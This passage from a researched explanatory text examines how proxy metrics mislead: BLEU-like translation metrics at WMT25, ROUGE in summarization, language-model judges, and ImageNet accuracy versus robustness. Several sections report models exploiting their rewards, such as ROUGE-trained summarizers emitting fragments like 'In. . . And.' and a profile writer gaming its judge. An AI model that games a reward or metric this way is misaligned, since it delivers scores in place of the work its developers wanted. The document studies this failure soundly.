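Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on a Hunyuan model with 7 billion parameters, ranked first in every language pair but one. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to raise its scores from a larger version of XCOMET and from a language-model judge that used the same method as the organizers' two judges. They had therefore trained on metrics closely related to three of the five in the ranking, though not on those exact metrics. Kocmi and colleagues say only that this training may explain what happened next.

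For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, was in the leading group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT's results varied enormously:

| From English to | Automatic rank | Human score | Rank by human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
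| Chinese | 1 | 88.2 | 2–4 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Japanese | 1 | 79.9 | 8–12 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 3.2 | 11–16 | 60.6 | 78.5 |

*The last two columns are human scores. Ranks are ranges because some differences are not statistically significant.*

The Chinese result is a success for metric-driven training. The system scored well above both Gemini and the professional translation, and the only entry ahead of it, Algharb, had used MBR and quality estimation. The system was decent for Japanese, but the automatic ranking placed it too high.

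### Egyptian Arabic

Shy-hunyuan-MT probably scored 3.2 because it wrote in the wrong dialect, not because it produced gibberish. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers and official documents across the Arab world. They describe this as a general tendency and don't single out Shy-hunyuan-MT.

Several details of the results fit this explanation. Nine of the 19 entries scored below 4, including a public translation service, and no entry scored between 4 and 29. It would be odd for nine systems to translate Arabic that badly and none to do it only somewhat badly. The annotators marked few errors, with an average of 0.4 major ones per passage, compared with 1.1 for Estonian, even though Estonian scores were much higher. The annotators' scores also had a correlation of 0.96 with one another, compared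 with 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. People rarely agree that closely about translation quality, but they would if most scores depended on one obvious feature.

If so, Shy-hunyuan-MT may have written good Arabic but still failed the task, which specified Egyptian Arabic. The automatic metrics were poorly suited to detecting this. Quality estimation programs usually have no input for the target language, so they cannot check for the requested dialect. XCOMET and MetricX could compare the output with an Egyptian reference, but they give credit for paraphrases. That ability made learned metrics better than BLEU, but it may have hurt them here, because they probably treated much of the difference between the dialects as paraphrase.

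For Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, the organizers didn't trust learned metrics and ranked systems with a version of chrF, a cruder metric. This was the only language pair in which Shy-hunyuan-MT did not come first in the automatic ranking. It ranked near the bottom of the systems that people went on to rate, and their score of 1.7 out of 100 confirmed that low ranking.

### What the training was worth

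None of this shows whether optimizing the metrics made translations worse, because nobody entered an earlier version of Shy-hunyuan-MT. Command A, a model from Cohere, allows something close to a before-and-after comparison. The organizers tested the ordinary model, and Cohere entered a version that had extra training on preferred translations and used MBR. People rated both in eight language pairs, and the automatic ranking placed the specialized version higher in all eight.

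Its average human score was also higher in six of them, although some of the gains were small. From English to Czech, for example, it rose from 76.4 to 82.6. It was slightly lower from Czech to German. For Egyptian Arabic it fell from 74.0 to 34.6, even as the automatic ranking improved. The two versions differed in several ways, so the metrics may not explain all of these changes. Still, optimizing metrics that are good overall but miss part of the task in one language could plausibly produce this pattern of gains in most languages and a large loss in that one.

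Shy-hunyuan-MT has a similar record. It was the best in ten language pairs among the "constrained" systems, which must have fewer than 20 billion parameters and be open for others to use. In seven of the 15 pairs with a human translation, its average score was higher than the translator's. It was a very good small system, but the automatic ranking wrongly placed it ahead of much larger ones in almost every language pair.

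### Changes in 2026

Before the human results came out, the organizers released *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which warned of a possible bias toward systems that use metrics to choose their outputs. For the next competition, WMT (2026) planned to publish no automatic ranking and to have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones. To keep this affordable, it planned to show annotators fewer and fewer translations from the weaker systems as the evaluation went on. It also planned a "contrastive" evaluation. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes one such method, in which people evaluate several translations at once. The organizers presented the outcome in Budapest in November 2026 in a paper subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", listed in the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page.

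Developers have meanwhile been looking for something better to optimize. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used human scores from WMT25 to test how well quality estimation picks the best of eight translations. Picking at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best learned metric found the top translation 18.2% of the time for Chinese and 17.5% for Russian. They then had language models compare the translations two at a time and chose the one with the most wins. With the best models as judges, this method found the top translation 22.2% of the time for Chinese and 37.0% for Russian.

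These figures are low partly because the human scores are noisy. Annotators' scores for Chinese had a correlation of only 0.23, so even a perfect judge would often miss the translation that happened to score highest. But the same noise affected the language models, and their rankings still agreed with people's far better than the metrics' rankings did. The metrics may also have had little left to contribute, because some of the WMT25 systems had already used them to choose or improve their translations.

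Pairwise judging has its own biases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker judges, gave inconsistent verdicts on about half of the Chinese pairs when the order of the two translations was reversed. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on about 13%, and the Amsterdam team chose it as the judge for their final system. The same model also wrote half of that system's candidates. Language models tend to favour outputs from their own family, so this is another form of metric interference.

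Cohere tried using a language-model judge as a training reward, which puts much more pressure on the judge. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports a language-model judge's scores on the WMT25 texts for each of five training stages. The paper discloses that its lead author also helps organize WMT. The first three stages brought the average score to 80.1, and reinforcement learning on the judge's scores then left it at 80.0. Translations had become more faithful to the source overall, but several languages with little training data had got worse, which the team attributes to the judge's weakness in those languages. They repaired the damage with a short final stage that targeted those languages and a few specific skills, without using the judge's score as a live reward, and the average rose to 81.8.

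## Summarization and the ROUGE score

Evaluating summaries by hand was as slow as evaluating translations. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly competition, relied on human judges, and Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), estimated that even a simple evaluation on that scale took over 3,000 hours. Lin instead proposed "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", a set of reference-based metrics whose design and name were both modelled on BLEU.

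BLEU measures how much of the output is in the reference (precision). ROUGE began as the reverse, a measure of how much of the reference is in the output (recall), which makes sense for a task in which leaving out something important is a serious fault. A long enough summary can have high recall without being any good, so most later papers report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Three versions are common:

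- *ROUGE-1* counts matching single words.
- *ROUGE-2* counts matching pairs of neighbouring words.
- *ROUGE-L* finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose the reference is "Police killed the gunman. Nobody else was hurt." and a system writes "The gunman killed police. Nobody was hurt." (The first sentence of each is close to one of Lin's examples.) All seven words of the summary are in the reference, so precision is 7/7. They cover seven of the reference's eight words, so recall is 7/8, and ROUGE-1 is 0.93. For ROUGE-2, only the word pairs "the gunman" and "was hurt" match, out of five pairs in the summary and six in the reference, which gives 0.36. For ROUGE-L, the five words in "the gunman" and "nobody was hurt" match, which gives 0.67. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100.

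A summary can name the wrong people as dead and still get a ROUGE-1 score of 93. Real systems score around 40 on news articles, mostly because they include different facts and use different words from the reference summary.

### One reference, many good summaries

Some of the early evidence for ROUGE was very good. For summaries of single news articles in the 2002 competition, systems' average ROUGE scores had a correlation of about 0.98 with human scores. For 100-word summaries of several documents, ROUGE-L's correlation was only 0.49 to 0.65. The human judges only compared each summary with one written by a person and estimated how much of its content the system had covered. The high correlations therefore show that ROUGE was good at estimating overlap with a reference, but they are weaker evidence of whether a reader would have liked the summary.

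That difference matters more for summaries than for translations, because the writer of a summary also has to decide what to leave out, and people disagree about this. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, had people summarize 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had drawn on. The average article had about 17 sentences, including 5.4 that at least one annotator marked but only 0.6 that three or more marked. The second number rose to 1.4 when the annotators had three specific questions to answer. With a single reference, a system loses points for choosing facts that another careful writer would also have chosen.

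Most researchers nevertheless used single references, one per article, because they could collect those in bulk. The standard dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs nearly 290,000 training articles with the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites published beside them.

On the CNN/DailyMail dataset, copying the first three sentences of the article gives a ROUGE-1 score of 40.24. Kryściński and colleagues compared this baseline with 13 published systems. Five scored lower, and the best scored only 1.35 points higher. The baseline does well because journalists put the most newsworthy facts first. When people marked the important sentences in these articles, nearly 60% of their choices fell in the first third. The systems had also learned to favor the opening, since their summaries overlapped far more with the first three sentences than with the references.

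Copying the opening of a news article is a reasonable way to summarize it, because a good opening is already a fair summary. But this does not work for a court judgment or a novel, and ROUGE scores on news did not reflect that.

### Training on ROUGE

With systems bunched so closely together, training directly on ROUGE was an obvious next step. The best-known attempt comes from Salesforce. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, started with a neural network that writes its own sentences instead of only copying them. Ordinary training had taught it to predict each next word of the human summary. They then used reinforcement learning:

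1. For each article, the model writes two summaries, one by sampling words according to their probabilities and one by always taking the most probable word.
2. A program computes ROUGE-L for both.
3. If the sampled summary scores higher, training makes its words more probable. If it scores lower, training makes them less probable.

A third version of the model combined this reward with the ordinary objective. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

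| CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed objective | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training purely on ROUGE-L gave the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. This is overoptimization, and a much clearer case than Google's experiment with BLEU, in which the human score hardly moved. (Raters saw only the finished models, so the summaries may have improved for a while before they got worse.)

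One of the test articles was about Jenson Button, a racing driver whose car broke down before the Bahrain Grand Prix. The ROUGE-trained model's summary began with a good sentence, nearly copied from the article, and ended with "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the summary from the model with ordinary training scored 41.58.

Stray common words like "in" and "and" have a fair chance of matching something in the reference. The definition of ROUGE-L may also have encouraged fragments. For a whole summary, Lin's rule compares each reference sentence with every output sentence separately and pools the matching words, so word order matters only within a sentence. In the example above, rewriting the output as "The gunman. Killed. Police. Nobody was hurt." would raise ROUGE-L from 0.67 to 0.93. If the Salesforce reward followed this rule,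 adding full stops was an easy way to raise it. ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward. It produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

The mixed objective prevented most of this damage. Ordinary training penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the word a human writer used next, so a model still trained to predict human summaries will rarely write something like "In. . . And." ROUGE does not measure whether a sentence continues the way human sentences normally do. The ordinary objective had a weight of only 0.0016, against 0.9984 for the reward, although the weights partly make up for the two objectives' different scales. Google had kept some ordinary training in its translator for a similar reason.

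For Button, the mixed model wrote complete sentences and scored 44.00, but it also called him somebody's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense. In the human ratings, it beat the ordinarily trained model by only about 0.3 points on each scale.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) reports a more extreme result with a different network. Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62, while readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14. The summaries typically began well and then drifted into nonsense. The paper says this model also had a mixed objective, so adding ordinary training to the reward is not a reliable safeguard. The decline was visible in one automatic score, ROUGE-2, which was not part of the reward and fell from 17.78 to 16.30.

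### Rewards that agree better with readers

Researchers had often validated ROUGE by averaging each system's scores over many articles, but reinforcement learning rewards one summary at a time. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared ROUGE scores for individual summaries with human ratings, using 2,500 summaries of 500 articles. The rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE. Only 39% of the summaries with good ROUGE-1 scores also had good human ratings.

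They argue that such weak scores mislead training, which is probably only part of the explanation. As with BLEU, random errors in the score mostly cancel out over many texts, but a model trained on it will learn to exploit systematic errors, such as credit for sentence fragments.

Böhm and colleagues then trained a model on the human ratings to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. It reads the article and the summary and needs no reference. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.505. They used it in place of ROUGE as the reward for an existing system, which first selects sentences from the article and then rephrases them:

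| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Human rating (1–3) | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% |

The learned reward produced better summaries, even though their ROUGE scores were lower. Only three people rated the summaries, which covered 20 articles, but the difference was statistically significant. Part of the improvement came from less repetition, since the number of summaries with redundant sentences fell from six to two.

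Scialom and colleagues tried another alternative, which blanks out a name in a sentence of the article and has a question-answering model fill the gap using only the summary. If the summary contains the important facts in readable form, the model should assign a high probability to the right name. This probability had a correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with at most 0.14 and 0.18 for ROUGE. They combined the question-answering scores with ROUGE-L, choosing the weights to fit human ratings, and trained a summarizer on the combined score. Relevance rose from 5.82 to 6.21 with no significant loss of readability. With equal weights, readability dropped to 5.94, which they attribute to the larger role of ROUGE-L.

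In 2020, OpenAI compared ROUGE with a learned reward on a larger scale.

### Factual accuracy

None of these human ratings measured factual accuracy separately. Kryściński and colleagues read 200 summaries by systems that write their own sentences and found factual errors in 60 of them. One summary identified a teacher who had tackled a gunman as the person who opened fire. Errors like this barely affect ROUGE, because most of the words still match the reference summary.

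In some datasets, the references made matters worse. XSum, a collection of BBC articles, uses each article's opening sentence as the reference and gives the system only the rest. That sentence often contains a first name or a date that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to check summaries of 500 articles. The annotators found unsupported content in 77% of the references and in between 73% and 79% of the summaries from each of the four systems tested. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but more than 90% of even the best system's additions were false. A system trained on these references learns to add details that aren't in its input, and its ROUGE score rises whenever a guessed word matches the reference.

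The system with the highest ROUGE score, which was trained on large amounts of text before being trained on summaries, also produced the most accurate summaries. But for individual summaries, ROUGE's correlation with faithfulness to the article was below 0.2. The correlation was 0.43 for an *entailment* model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Maynez and colleagues used this model to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article, which raised the share of fully supported summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% and lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.5 points. They warn that entailment is easy to game too, since an article always supports a copy of its own first sentence, and recommend using it together with a metric like ROUGE.

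### GPT-3 and lower ROUGE scores

By 2022, a developer could get a summary by asking a large language model for one. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 with BRIO, a leading system trained on the standard datasets, and T0, a smaller model that also follows instructions. Readers chose their favourite summaries of 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. The paper's ROUGE scores come from older articles in the standard test sets.

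| | Favourite, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Favourite, BBC | ROUGE-L, XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

*Percentages are majority votes of three readers and include some ties.*

For the BBC articles, ROUGE ranked the three systems in the reverse of the readers' order. Researchers already knew that small differences in ROUGE were unreliable, but they generally trusted gaps of five points or more. Here the gap was about 7 points for CNN and 20 for XSum.

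BRIO had learned to imitate the reference summaries, and GPT-3, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knew, had not. T0 likewise outscored GPT-3 on every dataset it had trained on and scored lower on the one it hadn't. So ROUGE was partly measuring whether a system had trained on the dataset. Similarly, BLEU had underrated Systran, the hand-written translation system.

The readers' tastes varied a lot, and all three agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. Goyal and colleagues also tested metrics that need no reference, including several for factual accuracy. None matched the readers' rankings on both kinds of news. Many of the metrics gave GPT-3 lower accuracy scores on CNN articles, although the researchers rarely found errors in its summaries. Developers had built and tested these metrics on older systems, which made different mistakes.

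### Language models as judges

In 2025 and 2026, researchers commonly have a language model read the article and score the summary. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, report that such judges are widely used for evaluation and as a source of training signals. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which the judge rates each summary of a legal case from 1 to 5 and is told to ignore length. The judge comes from a different model family than the summarizer, to avoid favouritism.

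To assess factual accuracy, researchers often have the judge check one claim at a time. *ReLay* (2026) did this with GPT-5.2 for plain-language summaries of medical research. The judge agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 sampled claims, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Agreement was only 60% on whether a summary reinforced bias against a group. Results also depend on which model is the judge. In a test on hotel descriptions, *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that some models consistently marked too many errors and others too few.

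These judges are much better than ROUGE at detecting a changed meaning. Vasava and Jiang inserted small errors into summaries, and two judge models gave their lowest ratings to summaries with swapped names or reversed statements, errors that barely change a ROUGE score. We can't tell from this study how often a judge misses such errors, because Vasava and Jiang kept only the cases in which the rating changed.

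Model judges have therefore fixed ROUGE's main fault as a measurement, but optimizing them can bring back some of the old problems, as it did for Cohere's translation model. In summarization, a length bias would be an obvious weakness for training to exploit. Developers now look for such failures. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewarded summaries for staying on topic, and two of its authors read 200 of them to check whether the model was just repeating topic words. They found no sign of it, perhaps because the reward also penalized length.

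A judge that isn't used in training can help with such checks. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to write short profiles of users, and one version learned to exploit its reward. A separate judge rated that version as less accurate and more repetitive, and people then verified the judge's verdicts.

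## ImageNet accuracy and performance outside the test set

Image classification is simpler to score than translation or summarization. Each photograph has a label, the system predicts one, and a program counts the matches, so it doesn't have to account for synonyms or word order. In the 2010s, the most closely watched score of this kind was accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the internet sorted into classes such as "barbershop" and "computer mouse".

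The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Researchers train systems on more than a million labelled photographs and test them on 50,000 others. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of test images for which a system's first guess matches the label. *Top-5 accuracy* is the share for which the label is among the system's five best guesses.

Accuracy on those 50,000 ImageNet photographs was the proxy metric for the goal of recognizing objects anywhere, as people do. This goal is also underspecified, because a person can recognize a chair from behind, through fog or in a child's drawing, but nobody can write down a rule for what makes something look like a chair.

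In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon switched to deep learning. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured top-1 accuracy at 56.5% for AlexNet and 35.1% for their own, rather weak version of the best earlier method. The best network they tested, from 2018, reached 82.9%. By some measures, such networks were more accurate than people.

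### A second test set from the same recipe

By then, researchers had spent years comparing designs and settings on the same test images. Some of the progress might therefore have been *overfitting* to the test set, meaning choices that happened to suit only those photographs. To find out, Recht and colleagues built a second test set, following the original method as closely as they could. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, in about the same period as the originals. Then they gave crowd workers the original instructions and paid them to pick out the photographs that showed each class. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten per class.

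Every system did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 points:

| | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher vectors (before deep learning) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

*Top-1 accuracy, in percent.*

With 10,000 images, chance can explain a difference of only about one percentage point. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

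The pattern of the drops is nevertheless evidence against simple overfitting. Later networks followed more rounds of tuning on the original test images, so overfitting should have given them the largest drops. Instead, each additional point of accuracy on the original set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the systems hardly changed. The experiment can't rule out that tuning inflated every score by about the same amount, since this would also leave the ranking intact.

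Recht and colleagues think it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. They had recorded what share of workers picked each image as an example of its class, and the main version of the new set roughly matched the original on this measure. With only images that at least 70% of workers had picked, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. With the images that workers picked most often, systems scored 2.1 points higher than on the original set. The rule for selecting images could therefore change accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks tuned to match it.

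The matching may also have been imperfect because of the regressional effect. Each image's share came from as few as ten workers, so some images had a high share by chance, and a different group of workers would have picked them less often.

Images that are harder for a network need not be harder for people. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on both test sets. ImageNet accuracy was a good guide to which network was better, but it did not reliably predict how often a network would be right about new photographs, even ones from the same website.

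### Elephant skin on a cat

A network can also get the right answer by using different cues than a person would. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the standard type in image recognition at the time.) They showed 1,280 such images to people and to networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

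Networks could score well on ImageNet without learning shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, and it still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy. They then repainted all the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which removed the original textures but mostly kept the shapes. When trained and tested on these images, the same network reached only 10.0%, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. After this training, ResNet-50 classified 81% of the cat-and-elephant cases by shape, so it had been able to learn shapes all along.

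However, the word "texture" may be misleading. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the mixed images also had texture all over the background, which made it an unusually strong cue, while people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. They tested the cues by removing one at a time. With texture blurred away, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy. When they cut each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up small shapes, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people.

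Both experiments suggest that these networks relied on small details much more than people do, whether or not "texture" is the right name for those details. The later study also found that better training helps: the same ResNet-50 design kept 62% of its accuracy on shuffled images when trained with a modern recipe. This fits an earlier result. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that the way researchers alter the training images affects this bias much more than the design of the network does.

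### Snow, blur and unfamiliar rooms

Once deployed, systems receive images that differ from their training and test data, a mismatch researchers call *distribution shift*. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) simulated some everyday causes of this shift by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and heavy compression, to the ImageNet test images at five levels of severity.

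ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged images (23.9% against 43.5%), but only about 23% fewer on damaged ones, averaged over the 15 kinds of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much the damage raised each network's error rate, and found almost no improvement since AlexNet. Newer networks were more accurate on damaged images mainly because they were more accurate on all images.

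ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, uses real photographs instead. Crowd workers photographed common objects in varied settings and positions, and 113 of the object types also occur in ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that accuracy was about 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet, but it criticizes the comparison because ObjectNet photographs are often cluttered and don't indicate which object the network should name. A follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), found that cropping the images to the object improved accuracy, but a large drop remained. Many of the photographs were also hard for people, so the 40-to-45-point drop overstates how far the networks fell short of human ability.

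### Effective robustness

By 2020, there were many proposed remedies, and papers typically supported them by showing higher accuracy on one of the difficult test sets. But better networks do better on almost every test set, so some of these gains might have had nothing to do with robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called *effective robustness*, which is a network's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the accuracy one would expect from its ordinary ImageNet score:

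effective robustness = accuracy under shift − expected accuracy

The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to the scores of ordinary networks. On the new test set of Recht and colleagues, it is roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a network that scores 75% on the original test should score about 63% on the new one. Taori and colleagues fit their line on a logarithmic scale, which makes little difference here.

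Suppose one technique raises this network's accuracy to 80% on the original test and 68.6% on the new one. The gain is useful, but the line predicts 68.6% for any network that scores 80% on the original test, so the network's effective robustness is zero. A second technique leaves the original score at 75% and raises the new one to 66%. This gives an effective robustness of about 3 points, even though accuracy is lower on both tests than with the first technique.

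Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness for 204 networks, 86 of which used a technique meant to improve robustness. Most of these techniques improved it little or not at all on unmodified photographs. Networks that did unusually well on artificially damaged images were hardly more likely to have effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set (a correlation of 0.24), and for networks hardened against deliberate attacks the correlation was −0.05. Researchers working on artificial damage had also been optimizing a proxy, and progress on it mostly didn't carry over to unmodified photographs.

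Some techniques did help with drawings and sculptures, and the predictions of networks hardened against attacks varied less between neighbouring video frames. But the hardened networks were less accurate to begin with, and on one of the two video test sets they remained about 8.5 points worse than ordinary networks even on the most difficult frames. Only training on much larger and more varied data helped on several kinds of natural shift, and the gains were small and inconsistent. One network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, while another trained on 300 million images from a Google collection gained nothing.

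### CLIP and broader training data

A year later, OpenAI's CLIP made a much larger difference. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained it to match 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with the names of the possible classes and picks the closest match. It can do this for ImageNet without training on any ImageNet labels, which researchers call *zero-shot* classification.

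Zero-shot CLIP was only about as accurate on ImageNet as ResNet-101, a network from 2015, but its accuracy fell much less on other images. It reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural distribution shifts by up to 75%.

OpenAI then fitted a simple classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but average accuracy on the seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on the test set that Recht and colleagues had modelled on ImageNet and fell by 1.9 to 4.7 points on four others, including ObjectNet.

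Retraining the whole network puts more optimization pressure on ImageNet accuracy. Results in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), for a smaller version of CLIP, show larger losses:

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Retrained on ImageNet | With WiSE-FT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 68.4 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Sketches | 48.3 | 45.1 | 51.6 |
| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | 77.6 | 65.6 | 75.1 |
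| Photographs that had fooled a ResNet-50 | 50.1 | 36.6 | 47.6 |

*Top-1 accuracy, in percent. WiSE-FT averages the parameters of the original and retrained networks.*

Retraining raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points but lowered it by 12 to 14 points on two other tests of the same ability, which is a fairly pure case of overoptimization. The losses were largely avoidable, since averaging the old and new networks recovered most of them and kept the gain on ImageNet.

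CLIP's robustness seems to come from its training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) used CLIP's method to train networks on ImageNet photographs and their captions, and found them no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. CLIP's own 400 million training images came from the internet and probably included many sketches, sculptures and oddly placed chairs. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that overlap between CLIP's training data and the test sets may explain part of its success.

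OpenAI's paper acknowledges this limit. CLIP recognized only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a very easy test set on which a simple formula applied to the raw pixels does better. Almost nothing in CLIP's training data resembled these digits. Broader data had reduced the number of images that were unfamiliar to CLIP, but had not given it a person's ability to handle unfamiliar images.

### Fifty networks with the same accuracy

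The comparisons so far have been between networks with different designs or training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the network's starting values. All 50 had nearly the same accuracy, 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

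On heavily pixelated images, the 50 copies had an average accuracy of 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the results followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would typically be about 11 points apart, compared with half a point on the ordinary test. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted its accuracy on damaged images. On ObjectNet, the copies' average accuracies differed much less, but any two copies gave different answers for about half of the photographs.

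D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified, because the data and the score do not determine which of many possible networks it will produce. (An underspecified goal, by contrast, lacks a formula for what people want.) A developer who picks the network with the best test score is choosing more or less at random on everything the test leaves out. The developer needs a different test, because a more accurate score on the same kind of images would not help.

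The same thing happened with a system meant for clinics. The team trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Their scores varied more on these photographs than on the standard test. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, but the team calculated that the small sample was unlikely to explain the wider spread.

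### Reading the hospital instead of the disease

Medical imaging also offers a clear case of a network exploiting a flaw in its test data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

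The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from hospitals in Indiana. The first figure was higher because of the mix of patients. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH, so a rule that ignored the lungs and scored every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have an AUC of 0.861.

The network could easily follow such a rule. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, it was right more than 99.9% of the time for Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Among patients from a single source, where knowing the source didn't help, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

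To test this explanation, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

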